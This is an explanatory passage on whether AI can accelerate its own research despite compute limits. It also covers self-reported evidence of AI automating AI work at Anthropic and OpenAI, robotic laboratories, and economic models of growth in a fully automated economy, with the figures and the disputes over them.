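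An AI that could do a researcher's whole job would add an enormous amount of research labour but no chips. Some people expect this to cause a "software-only intelligence explosion", in which AI systems find better algorithms, these produce more and smarter AI researchers, and progress keeps accelerating on the same hardware. Others expect the new researchers to spend most of their time waiting for access to chips.

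The optimists mainly argue that researchers can make up for scarce experiments by thinking harder. They can choose experiments more carefully, test ideas on small models, and rewrite programs to run faster. The sceptics answer that researchers eventually have to test ideas at full scale, and that rewriting can only speed up a program so much. If a program already uses half of a chip's peak speed, rewriting it can at most double its speed.

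Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the question with data. In their model,

improvement in *A* per year = θ · *A*^φ · *F*(*K*, *L*)^λ

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *K* is research compute, *L* is the labour of people and AI systems, and θ is a constant. *F* combines compute and labour through a CES function, the kind of production function described earlier. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. The exponent φ measures whether past improvements make the next one easier or harder to find.

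If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is below one, a fixed stock of chips caps *F*, and growth can explode only if φ exceeds 1. But then a fixed staff of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above one, an explosion requires only that φ + λ exceed 1, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

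### Why two estimates disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between computing and staff from 2014 to 2024. Computing got much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the estimate depends on how far the companies shifted towards it. The data cover only 27 company-years.

The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58 if the companies were buying computing power, which means researchers and compute can easily replace each other. The estimate is −0.10 if they were buying experiments close to the size of the largest current models. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are needed in fixed proportions.

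The same data can support both answers. Suppose that computing gets ten times cheaper while the largest training runs grow a hundredfold, so that an experiment at the largest scale costs ten times more. Over the same years, the companies spend a growing share of their budgets on chips. If we measure what they bought in computing power, they spent more on something that got cheaper, as people do when one input can replace another. If we measure it in large experiments, they spent more on something that got more expensive, as people do when they can't manage without it.

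Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This makes the number of large experiments constant, so the data contain no cases of a company choosing to run more or fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu concede that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. The estimate of 2.58 falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, with a standard error large enough that the true value could be below one. When compute prices are calculated differently, it is 0.89, which would make compute a bottleneck, although the paper describes the result as qualitatively similar.

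A more promising approach is to use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. If researchers can learn the same thing from a model a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand experiments with the compute that one would have used. AI systems that did this better than people would loosen the compute limit without any new chips. Some evidence counts against relying on this approach. Work by Gundlach and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models (about 2.5-fold a year) than for small ones (1.5-fold). Methods that help only at large scale are hard to discover through small experiments.

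AI companies could test how labour and compute each affect research progress by giving teams random amounts of both, though this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Some models leave out limits on compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for instance, studies when AI can replace human researchers but explicitly excludes shortages of compute for experiments or training.

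### What AI companies report about themselves

The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research comes from the companies that sell AI. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says the public evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. All the figures in this part are self-reported.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September, Anthropic added an index of how much of its AI research is automated. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work, up from under 1 percent in February. This means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. No part of the measured work is fully autonomous.

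OpenAI uses a different measure. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. OpenAI also says it has built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

| Self-reported figure | Reason for caution |
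|---|---|
| Anthropic's engineers merge 8 times as much code per day as in 2024 | This counts lines of code, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain |
| Anthropic's research staff produce about 4 times as much with AI | This is the median guess of 130 employees, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be lower |
| Claude made a small training program run 52 times faster; a skilled person needs 4 to 8 hours to reach 4 times | The result depends on how inefficient the original program was |
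| Claude chose a better next step than a researcher in 64% of 129 cases | Anthropic picked cases where the researcher had taken a detour; where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time |
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research work | Anthropic based the ratings on internal messages and documents, and no standard method exists |
| OpenAI uses 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | This measures work given to agents, and doesn't show how many researchers they could replace |

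Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes how Anthropic built its index, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* mentions the further risk of using AI to judge work done by AI. The point about OpenAI's agents comes from eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, which adds that much of their work is coding, troubleshooting and monitoring experiments.

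In a test that went beyond coding, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, although people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, which supports the sceptics' point about scale.

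These figures are strong evidence that AI is speeding up the engineering side of AI research, but much weaker evidence of how quickly the models themselves improve. Anthropic reports that people now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it, and that staff have far more ideas than they can pursue.

### How strong the feedback loop is

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists that includes Whitfill and Wu, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no increase in human labour or compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Acceleration sustains itself if

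*r* · *e* · 6.5 > 1

Here *r* is the percentage by which algorithms become more efficient when research effort grows by 1 percent. Research effort combines people, AI researchers and compute for experiments. *e* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. The 6.5 comes from past models and means that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points.

Cunningham and colleagues set *r* to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. Each extra index point then has to add at least 15 percent to research effort. For comparison, they calculate that Claude gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8 in 2026. If AI made Anthropic's staff four times as productive over roughly the same period, each point added

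4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9 percent

They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

This conclusion is very sensitive to the inputs. One estimate the paper cites has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research effort still tripling, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to around 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. But a fourfold gain in staff productivity raises research effort by less than that, because experiments also need chips. If staff account for a third of research costs, as another cited estimate suggests, each point adds only about 3 percent. In METR (2026), a short note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham say that the evidence for any particular bottleneck isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

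An acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose training has two equally expensive parts and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that part free, the total cost would fall by only half. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, because AI will probably help most with work that is easy to check, such as making a program run faster. It may help much less with choosing a new model design, because checking one requires a large training run.

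Time also limits the process. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines the "generation time", or how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes. Capabilities can approach infinity at a fixed date, as some economic models predict, only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. As long as each new generation of AI needs weeks of training, growth can be faster than exponential but not explosive in this strict sense.

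### How a robotic laboratory works

In physical research, the equivalent of a training run is a robotic laboratory, often called a self-driving laboratory. For experiments with liquids, a robot usually uses a row of pipettes to fill the 96 or 384 small wells of a plastic plate, each with a slightly different mixture. An arm carries the plate to a warm incubator and then to an instrument that measures, for example, how brightly each well glows. Scheduling software times the steps so that one machine doesn't hold up another.

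The results go to a program that chooses the next experiments. A common method, Bayesian optimisation, predicts the outcome of every untested mixture and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then picks mixtures that are predicted to perform well or whose predictions are very uncertain. After each round, the new results improve the predictions.

Automated laboratories avoid many of the difficulties of general-purpose robots because engineers design the whole room around the machines. Plates have standard sizes, and every object has a fixed place. People usually still restock chemicals, clear blockages and repair equipment. Powders are harder for machines to handle than liquids because they clump, stick to containers and flow unevenly.

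### The A-Lab's new materials

The best-known robotic laboratory is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, which makes inorganic powders. Szymanski, Ceder and colleagues described its first long run in *Nature* in November 2023. The lab tried to make 58 compounds that calculations had predicted would be stable and that nobody was known to have made. Software trained on published papers suggested recipes. Robots weighed and mixed the starting powders, heated them in furnaces and ground up the products. An X-ray machine recorded the pattern of X-rays scattered by each powder, which depends on how the atoms are arranged, and software used it to identify the compounds present. If a recipe gave a poor yield, another program proposed a different one.

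In 17 days, the A-Lab tried 355 recipes, about 21 a day, and reportedly made 41 of its 58 target compounds. Only 37 percent of the recipes produced their target, so quick retries accounted for much of the lab's success.

A few months later, the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues rechecked the results in the journal *PRX Energy* and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found that the software often matched X-ray patterns badly. They also found a problem with the predictions, which assumed that different metals occupy separate, regular positions in a crystal, although in real powders the metals often mix at random. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. Ceder replied that a human expert could analyse the patterns better, but that the purpose had been to show what an autonomous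 laboratory could do.

The dispute was almost entirely about measurement and analysis. The robots mixed, heated and scanned hundreds of samples with little help, which supports Ceder's defence. But if a laboratory misidentifies its products, its software will also learn from those errors, and working faster will produce more of them.

### Autonomous runs in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University reported a way to get more data from each experiment. Their laboratory makes quantum dots, tiny crystals whose colour depends on their size, by pumping chemicals through a narrow tube. Earlier systems tested one mixture at a time and measured it once, after the reaction had settled, which could take up to an hour. The new system changes the mixture continuously and measures it every half second. It collected at least ten times as much data in the same time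 and used less of the chemicals. The method works because the reactions are fast and the instrument can take measurements through the tube, so it wouldn't help with a powder that has to be heated in a furnace for hours.

A larger run followed in February 2026, when OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory. They wanted to lower the cost of making proteins without living cells, which is done by mixing DNA with the molecules that cells use to build proteins. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, software checked that the robots could make them, and the laboratory sent back the results. In six rounds, the robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. The companies reported making their test protein for $422 a gram, 40 percent less than the best earlier result of $698.

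This is a more convincing success than the A-Lab's, because the amount of protein in a well is much easier to measure than the structure of an unknown crystal. However, the companies tested only one protein, which is unusually easy to measure because it glows. People still prepared and loaded chemicals and helped improve the procedures.

### Instant thinking and slow experiments

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which people spend 60 thinking and 40 running experiments. If AI does the thinking instantly, the project still takes 40 days, so it is only

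100 / 40 = 2.5

times faster. More generally, if thinking takes a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole program. Making the thinking ten times faster speeds up this project 2.2-fold, and making it instant would add little more. If experiments took 90 percent of the time, as they may in some clinical research, instant thinking would save only a tenth of the total.

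The example assumes that the experiments stay the same, but AI would also plan them differently. The table compares a project of 40 one-day experiments with one that has 20 one-day experiments followed by a 20-day endurance test.

| Change | 40 one-day experiments | 20 one-day experiments, then a 20-day test |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking becomes instant | 40 days (2.5 times faster) | 40 days (2.5 times faster) |
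| Four experiments also run at once | 10 days (10 times) | 25 days (4 times) |
| Simulation also rules out three in five experiments | 4 days (25 times) | 22 days (4.5 times) |

The project with short experiments can therefore become much faster, while the one that needs a long test stays slow. Engineers can sometimes shorten endurance tests by making conditions harsher. Many chemical reactions roughly double in speed with every 10 °C rise in temperature, so an oven 10 °C hotter might cut the 20-day test to ten days and make the second project about eight times faster. But heat can cause failures that would never happen in normal use.

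Earlier results help researchers choose later experiments, so running every experiment at once isn't a complete solution. Suppose a chemist is looking for the best of 1,000 possible oven temperatures, and each test shows whether the best one is higher or lower. If she runs one test at a time, she can halve the range with each result and finish after ten tests. Finishing in fewer rounds, by running several tests at once, takes more tests in total.

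| Rounds | Tests in each round | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 1 | 999 | 999 |

If each round takes a week, a researcher can save seven weeks by running 27 tests instead of ten, but saving the last week takes more than 900 extra tests. GPT-5's protein project could run six rounds of about 6,000 mixtures each because testing a mixture in a small well costs little, whereas an AI that designs jet engines could not order 6,000 engines a week.

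Simulation can replace some robotic experiments with computation. It is most useful where scientists understand the physics well, such as airflow over a wing. In other areas, simulations can miss important behavior. The A-Lab's calculations, for example, were precise but left out the disorder that occurs in real crystals. Better AI could improve simulations, but it would need real measurements to check them.

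Some of the slowest steps in research depend on living things. Human cells in a dish usually take about a day to divide, and a trial to test whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years must last five years unless an earlier sign, such as cholesterol, reliably predicts the outcome. Anthropic, which has good reason to be optimistic about AI, accepts that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Institutions also add delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the key American regulatory meeting on Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the final trial results, possibly because the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

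How much these limits matter for a particular technology is largely unknown. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult specific inventions are. It proposes choosing a technology, stating exactly how many AI workers and machines are available, and estimating how long development would take. The only public example it identifies is Binder's design for a solar power system built by robots.

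## How fast a fully automated economy could grow

Companies could build many more factories, but they would not have enough workers to staff them. The workforce grows slowly however much companies invest, so each extra machine adds less output than the one before. Binder notes that people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If machines could do every job, a company could manufacture the workers for a new factory along with its equipment, and the thousandth factory could be as productive as the first.

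Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review the economic models of this change. In the simplest one, machines can replace people completely, and output is

*Y* = *A* · *K* + *B* · *L*

Here *K* is the number of machines, *L* the number of people, and *A* and *B* are what each machine and each person produces in a year. If the only product is machines, *A* is the number of new machines one machine can build in a year. *L* stays fixed, but reinvesting output increases *K*. If machines and people each produce half of output at the start, people's share falls to 3 percent after the number of machines has doubled five times. By then the size of the workforce hardly affects growth.

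None of this requires new science. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would greatly raise growth under almost any standard assumptions, but automating research alone might not. If research also increases *A*, each machine builds more machines each year than the last, and growth accelerates.

### A machine that makes machines

The growth formula for energy systems also works for machines in general. If *s* is the share of output that goes into new machines and *d* is the fraction of machines that wear out each year, the number of machines grows at the rate

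*g* = *s* · *A* − *d*

Suppose a workshop has $1 million of machine tools. After paying for materials, it makes $600,000 of new tools a year, and 10 percent of its tools wear out. If it keeps everything it makes, it grows at 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 a year and doubles in about 1.4 years. If it sells half, it grows at only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and takes three and a half years to double. Halving reinvestment cuts growth by more than half because the workshop has to replace its worn-out tools before it can expand. (As a continuous rate, 0.5 adds up to 65 percent over twelve months.)

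Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, applies similar arithmetic to American manufacturing. In 2022 the sector added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note gives these figures in billions, evidently by mistake.) Dividing the capital by the annual value added gives a doubling time of about two years. With continuous reinvestment and 8 percent of the capital wearing out each year, the formula gives a growth rate of 0.40 per year and a doubling time of 1.7 years.

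But factories also depend on power stations, mines and roads, which would have to expand at the same pace. An estimate that leaves out the capital these need overstates how fast the economy could grow.

### Many industries at once

Suppose an economy has only two industries, a machine factory and a power station. The factory needs $1 of machines and 20 cents of electricity for every $1 of machines it makes in a year. The power station needs $4 of machines for every $1 of electricity it sells in a year. Making $100 of new machines a year therefore takes $100 of machines in the factory and $80 in the power station. The economy can grow at 100/180, or about 56% a year, before accounting for wear. Counting only the factory's machines would give a rate of 100% a year.

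With hundreds of industries, the same calculation becomes

*x* = *Mx* + *Wx* + *gKx*

Here *x* lists the yearly output of every industry. For each dollar of output, *M* records the materials and services that an industry uses up, *W* the worn-out equipment it replaces, and *K* the equipment and buildings it needs. All output goes to these uses or to expansion, and none to consumption. Only one value of *g* satisfies the equation when every industry produces something. This value is the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output.

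*The AI Industrial Explosion* computes this rate for the United States from the government's 2017 input-output tables, which cover 398 industries, and official figures on equipment and buildings. The method has worked well in ordinary times. In 1945 its inventor, the economist Wassily Leontief, projected American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. But the mix of industries in 1950 was much the same as in the economy he had measured, while an economy growing at its maximum rate would have a very different mix from today's. Construction would rise from 5 to 20 percent of output, machinery from 1 to 17 percent and basic metals from under 1 to 7 percent. Robots and data centres would together make up only about 2 percent.

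With free labour and today's working hours, other rich countries have maximum rates broadly similar to that of the United States, ranging from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. Binder sets aside much higher figures for Ireland and the United Kingdom because he thinks the data are distorted.

### From 0.85 to 0.32

Binder starts with free labour and adds one cost at a time. In his main case, plants have staff around the clock, as in a wartime emergency, but still stop for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. The last column shows the theoretical limit, in which plants never stop.

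| Added assumption | Growth a year | Doubling time | Growth if plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 10 months | 1.38 |
| Companies pay for robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months | 1.26 |
| Mining and fuel take twice as much capital | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.20 |
| New capital takes time to come into use | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months | 0.57 |

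In Binder's model, robots and computing lower growth very little because he assumes that they are cheap. He assumes that a $30,000 robot works nearly all week and replaces about four people, so it costs $7,500 per worker. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive reduces growth in the model from 0.79 to 0.46 and raises the doubling time from 11 months to 18, although he writes in his August essay that such an increase would not affect growth significantly. Present robots are even more expensive than that. A $150,000 robot that works 80 hours a week at 40 percent of human speed replaces 0.8 of a worker, so it costs about $190,000 per worker, or 25 times Binder's figure. His result therefore applies to an economy that already has good, cheap robots.

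Mining gets harder as companies use up the best deposits, because a mine has to process twice as much rock if the ore contains half as much metal. The copper content of mined ore has fallen from roughly 2 percent in 1900 to 0.5 percent today. Binder estimates that copper mines would need 1.4 times as much capital per tonne in an economy twice the present size, and 3.3 times as much in one ten times the present size. In ore with less than about 0.1 percent copper, most of the metal is locked inside ordinary silicate minerals, and extracting it could take hundreds of times more energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring before ore grades fall that low, although it needs thicker cables. Iron matters more for machinery, and even at ten times today's output its mines would need only 1.4 times as much capital per tonne.

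If all mining and drilling took five times as much capital, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.50 a year, and at ten times it would fall to 0.32. Oil and gas account for most of this effect. Costlier metal extraction alone would lower growth by only about 0.02 a year.

### Waiting for buildings

Half-built factories tie up capital in the same way as unfinished nuclear reactors. If *a* is the growth rate without delays and capital waits τ years on average before it comes into use, the actual rate is the solution of

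*g* · *e*^(*g*τ) = *a*

Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Six months corresponds to a year of construction, because the average wait is about half the construction time. Equipment and buildings each make up about half of the capital, so the overall average wait is 0.29 years. Putting this and *a* = 0.70 into the formula gives 0.59, the same result as the full model.

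Building a large factory in a year is quick but possible, since Tesla's Shanghai plant took less. Grid connections and transmission lines take much longer. If projects took four years to build, making the average wait two years, the growth rate would be only 0.35 even if people reinvested everything.

### How much people consume

Consumption makes the largest difference in the table. Binder uses a standard economic formula for how fast an economy should grow if people weigh consumption now against consumption later:

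*g* = (*g*\* − ρ) / η

Here *g*\* is the maximum growth rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When ρ is small, people reinvest nearly everything if η is 1, and the economy grows at about half its maximum rate if η is 2. Most estimates of η lie between 1 and 2.

The resulting 0.32 amounts to growth of 38 percent a year. It also implies far more reinvestment than today, when most investment only replaces old equipment. Binder thinks competition would keep reinvestment high. If two countries started out equal and one reinvested everything to grow at 0.80 a year while the other grew half as fast, the first would be more than twice the size of the second after two years. Trammell and Korinek are less sure which way reinvestment would move, because higher returns may raise or lower the share of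 income that people save. But they show that in a model with steadily improving machines, saving would not normally fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating.

The choice of energy source could matter almost as much. Doubling the capital that mining needs is supposed to cover the cost of replacing fossil fuels too, but that assumption looks too optimistic. Binder's separate calculation gives a maximum growth rate of 0.45 per year, before any delays, for an economy that runs on solar power with four-hour batteries. His average delay would reduce that to about 0.40. If consumption then slowed growth in the same proportion as in the table, the rate would be about 0.22 and output would double roughly every three years.

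### A check from a simpler model

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reach a similar conclusion without input-output tables. In their model, AI workers and other capital both grow through investment, and technology stays the same. Output grows by more than 30 percent a year, their threshold for "explosive growth", if

cost of an AI worker ≤ *s*^(10/7) × $150,000

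where *s* is again the share of output that people reinvest. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that enough computing hardware to match one brain costs about $15,000, using Carlsmith's central estimate and 2023 prices. Growth is then explosive if *s* is at least 20 percent, which many countries have managed. They find that delays of a few years between investing and getting the new workers lower the predicted growth only slightly.

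The $15,000 covers only computing. Adding Binder's $7,500 robot raises the required saving rate to about 27 percent, which is still possible. Adding the slow robot at $190,000 per worker makes explosive growth impossible in this model, even if people reinvest everything they produce. Both approaches therefore depend heavily on a large fall in the cost of robot labour.

### Getting there from today's economy

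Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines to grow at its maximum rate. To estimate how long changing this mix would take, Binder built a second model with 71 industries. At each moment, the model sets how much of its existing capacity each industry uses and where to invest, while keeping consumption at or above its present level. He uses electricity and other utilities as a rough measure of the whole economy because every industry needs them.

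American production of machinery and metals is small compared with what rapid growth requires, so the economy can redirect enough resources to double it within months. Electricity generation grows more slowly because it is already large and needs a lot of capital for each dollar of output.

| Assumptions, with plants running round the clock | First doubling of electricity | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|
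| No delays, all output beyond today's consumption reinvested | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Half-year delay, up to 50% of output reinvested | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| One-year delay, up to 30% reinvested | 6.7 years | more than 3 years |

The second doubling is faster because by then the economy has many more industries that make capital goods. Reinvesting more than about 70 percent would not shorten the first doubling, because the machine makers could not expand any faster. Tearing down shops and offices for their materials would save a few months at most, because most buildings are in use and houses contain little that is useful for building power stations.

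In a simpler version, investors put 13 percent of national output each year into a separate sector in which robots do all the work, and total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1 percent, doubling takes about twelve years. Investing 130 times less delays the doubling by only about seven years because the sector's own growth supplies most of its capital.

In these models, AI and robots can already do every job at the start, and a perfectly informed planner directs investment. Real investors would take time to recognise the opportunity, and the first automated construction crews would make mistakes. But companies would probably have built many of the necessary machines while AI was still improving. Binder expects the boom to make physical goods more expensive at first, as investors bid for the same machine tools and building crews. He also thinks more people might work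 in factories for a while.

### Different ways of making things

So far, Binder has assumed that every industry keeps its 2017 methods, with robots replacing workers. Those methods suit an economy where labour is expensive and borrowing is cheap. When he lets industries change their methods, using only technology that exists or once existed, his central estimate of the maximum growth rate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, a doubling time of four to eight months.

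The change he is most confident about is getting rid of whatever exists only for human workers, such as offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments. Without them, and with construction as fast as the best current projects, the limit is 0.88 a year. Other changes are less certain:

- Companies could build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, for the same reason that a fast-growing economy could use short-lived solar panels.
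- AI managers could bring ordinary plants closer to the best ones.
- Factories could use more labour and less equipment, because a robot and its computing would cost only about 8 percent of a human wage.

Together these changes raise the limit to between 1.28 and 1.41. Binder also allows production methods from older American tables, going back to 1947, for goods that have changed little. Mills and smelters used more workers and less machinery in those days, which is an advantage if labour is nearly free. Combining the old methods with most of the other changes raises the limit to as much as 1.84.

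Delays reduce growth by a larger share at these speeds. By the formula for waiting time, an average delay of 0.29 years takes away a sixth of growth when *a* is 0.70, but a third when *a* is 2. Binder also did not recalculate the cost of depleted resources for the new methods, and none of these rates allows for consumption. Present-day solar farms would limit even an economy with improved methods to 0.48 a year (see the section on energy), so the faster estimates rely on fossil fuels or on solar equipment that takes much less energy to make.

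### People working under AI direction

Forethought expects an industrial explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing growth of physical production, to happen in three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers through phones or wearable devices, plan whole factories and coordinate large projects. This stage needs no advances in robotics, so it could begin as soon as AI can do most office work.

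Forethought estimates that better instructions would make workers about twice as productive and that better management would make firms about three times as productive. Moving office workers into manual jobs would double output again. Multiplied together and rounded, these gains give about ten times today's physical output.

That seems too high. A firm may outperform its rivals because it has newer machines or a better location, which advice can't give every firm. Binder finds that a top American plant gets about 50 percent more from its inputs than an average one, and he attributes only about a third of this gap to things AI could improve. On his figures, better management would raise output by less than 20 percent, rather than threefold. Ten times as much physical output would also need far more materials and electricity, and in Binder's transition model electricity takes several years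 to double even with robots to build power stations. AI direction could still usefully raise output early on, particularly where workers are badly organised or untrained.

In the second stage, robots run the factories and build more robots. Forethought also calculates how soon a robot could pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that did $240,000 of work a year would take five months. But building new factories at that speed would be extremely expensive, so Forethought estimates a doubling time of about a year. Elsewhere it gives "a few years", which is closer to Binder's results that include delays and consumption. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

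Robots should get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. If they follow the pattern of the whole economy, their cost halves and their growth rate doubles each time their number doubles three times. Starting from a one-year doubling time, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. The number of robots would reach infinity after six years, so something must slow growth before then, such as limited energy or materials, or some other machine that doesn't get cheaper as quickly.

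The third stage, nanotechnology, would use very small machines to build larger ones. Forethought argues from biology that these machines might double in days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. But these animals eat food that other organisms have made, while a machine economy would have to produce its own inputs from rock, air and sunlight, so their doubling times are weak evidence of how fast it could grow.

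### Diminishing returns and the historical record

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that forecasts such as Erdil and Besiroglu's draw on a model with constant returns to capital, in which each new machine adds as much output as the last. Full automation removes the usual reason for diminishing returns, a shortage of workers, but land and minerals would still be limited.

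Trammell and Korinek consider a case in which such a resource is fixed and earns 5 percent of income, slightly more than natural resources do now, and capital can replace it partly but never entirely. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, full automation raises long-run growth from about 1.5 to 20 percent a year, still well short of doubling every year. Without better technology, growth would eventually stop. If the fixed resource were harder to replace, it would cap output. They don't expect this soon, partly because the world uses less than a five-thousandth as much energy as it receives from the sun.

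In Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection?*, the sceptic points out that American growth has stayed near 2 percent a year for more than a century, despite electricity, industrial chemistry and computers. Besiroglu answers that AI could substitute for human labour. Earlier technologies made workers more productive but always needed more of them for further growth. The historical record is therefore good evidence about growth if AI leaves some essential tasks to people, but much weaker evidence about growth under full automation.

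### What the tables might hide

An input-output table treats everything within a category as interchangeable. A dollar of machinery counts the same whether it is part of a conveyor belt or part of an ASML lithography machine, even though a conveyor maker couldn't switch to making lithography equipment. If production of one hard-to-make component grew slowly and the component had no substitute, it could hold back the whole economy without showing up in the calculation.

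More detailed tables have so far given slightly higher growth rates. For the United States, with free labour and today's hours, Binder gets 0.54 with 45 industries, 0.57 with 71 and 0.61 with 398. This is some evidence against hidden bottlenecks, but not very strong, because the official data on capital cover only about 70 groups of industries, and the 398-industry estimate uses each group's figure for every industry in it. The 2017 tables also have no separate industry for robots, so Binder represents them with a blend of machinery, electronics, cars and electrical equipment.

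The assumption of fixed methods is less of a problem. It leaves out improvements that would speed up growth, and companies short of a component would have a strong incentive to design around it. How long that would take for a lithography machine or a turbine blade depends on engineering details that input-output tables don't include.

### Would anyone want so much?

Machines that only build more machines are worthless unless people eventually want what they produce. Binder argues that demand would last a long time, since giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Growing output tenfold takes 3.3 doublings, or about seven years at a growth rate of 0.32 per year. Demand for military equipment could continue beyond that.

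People might also prefer goods and services provided by other people, which could limit growth. Erdil and Besiroglu think those who raise this objection often don't take seriously the possibility of AI that could flexibly replace human labour across many kinds of work. Trammell and Korinek describe a case where machines can build more machines without human help, but people are still needed to make consumer goods. If capital earns a third of the income from those goods, consumption grows a third as fast as capital, so when machines grow at a rate of 0.6 a year, consumption grows at 0.2.

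### Regulation

Governments could refuse permits for robot factories or limit the use of AI. Binder doubts that such restrictions would last, because the work would move to a neighbouring state or a rival country, which would soon be much richer. Erdil and Besiroglu also think that preventing explosive growth would usually require lasting global cooperation between governments, and that enforcement would get harder as the cost of training AI fell. They still count regulation among the main reasons to doubt that explosive growth will happen.

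These arguments are about whether governments could stop growth, which is much harder than slowing it. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, an introduction to an interview with Binder, describes his result as roughly annual doubling "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". His calculations don't support the claim about regulation. His fastest construction times leave out permits, and if permits pushed the average wait to two years, doubling would take about two years even with no consumption.

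### A possible rate and a likely one

In the forum post *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) accepts that Binder has shown an industrial explosion to be possible but thinks his work provides very little evidence of how likely it is. This assessment is fair, because a Von Neumann growth rate is the maximum for an economy that has already automated everything. Binder partly agrees, writing that forecasts of slow growth amount to predicting that full automation won't happen, and that this prediction may be right.

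Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth before 2100 at about even. They review nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks, the difficulty of aligning AI with human goals and the pace of automation, and conclude that none decisively rules out explosive growth. They say many critics name a limit without calculating how much growth it would allow. They warn against much confidence in their estimate, because several objections are credible and economists have never been able to test their growth models on an economy growing by 30 percent a year.

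## Forecasts built on the preconditions

Forecasters who use missing technologies to estimate a date usually do so in one of two ways. Some list everything that has to happen by a deadline and multiply the probabilities. Others pick the input that seems likely to arrive last and extrapolate the growth of its supply.

### Ten steps to 2043

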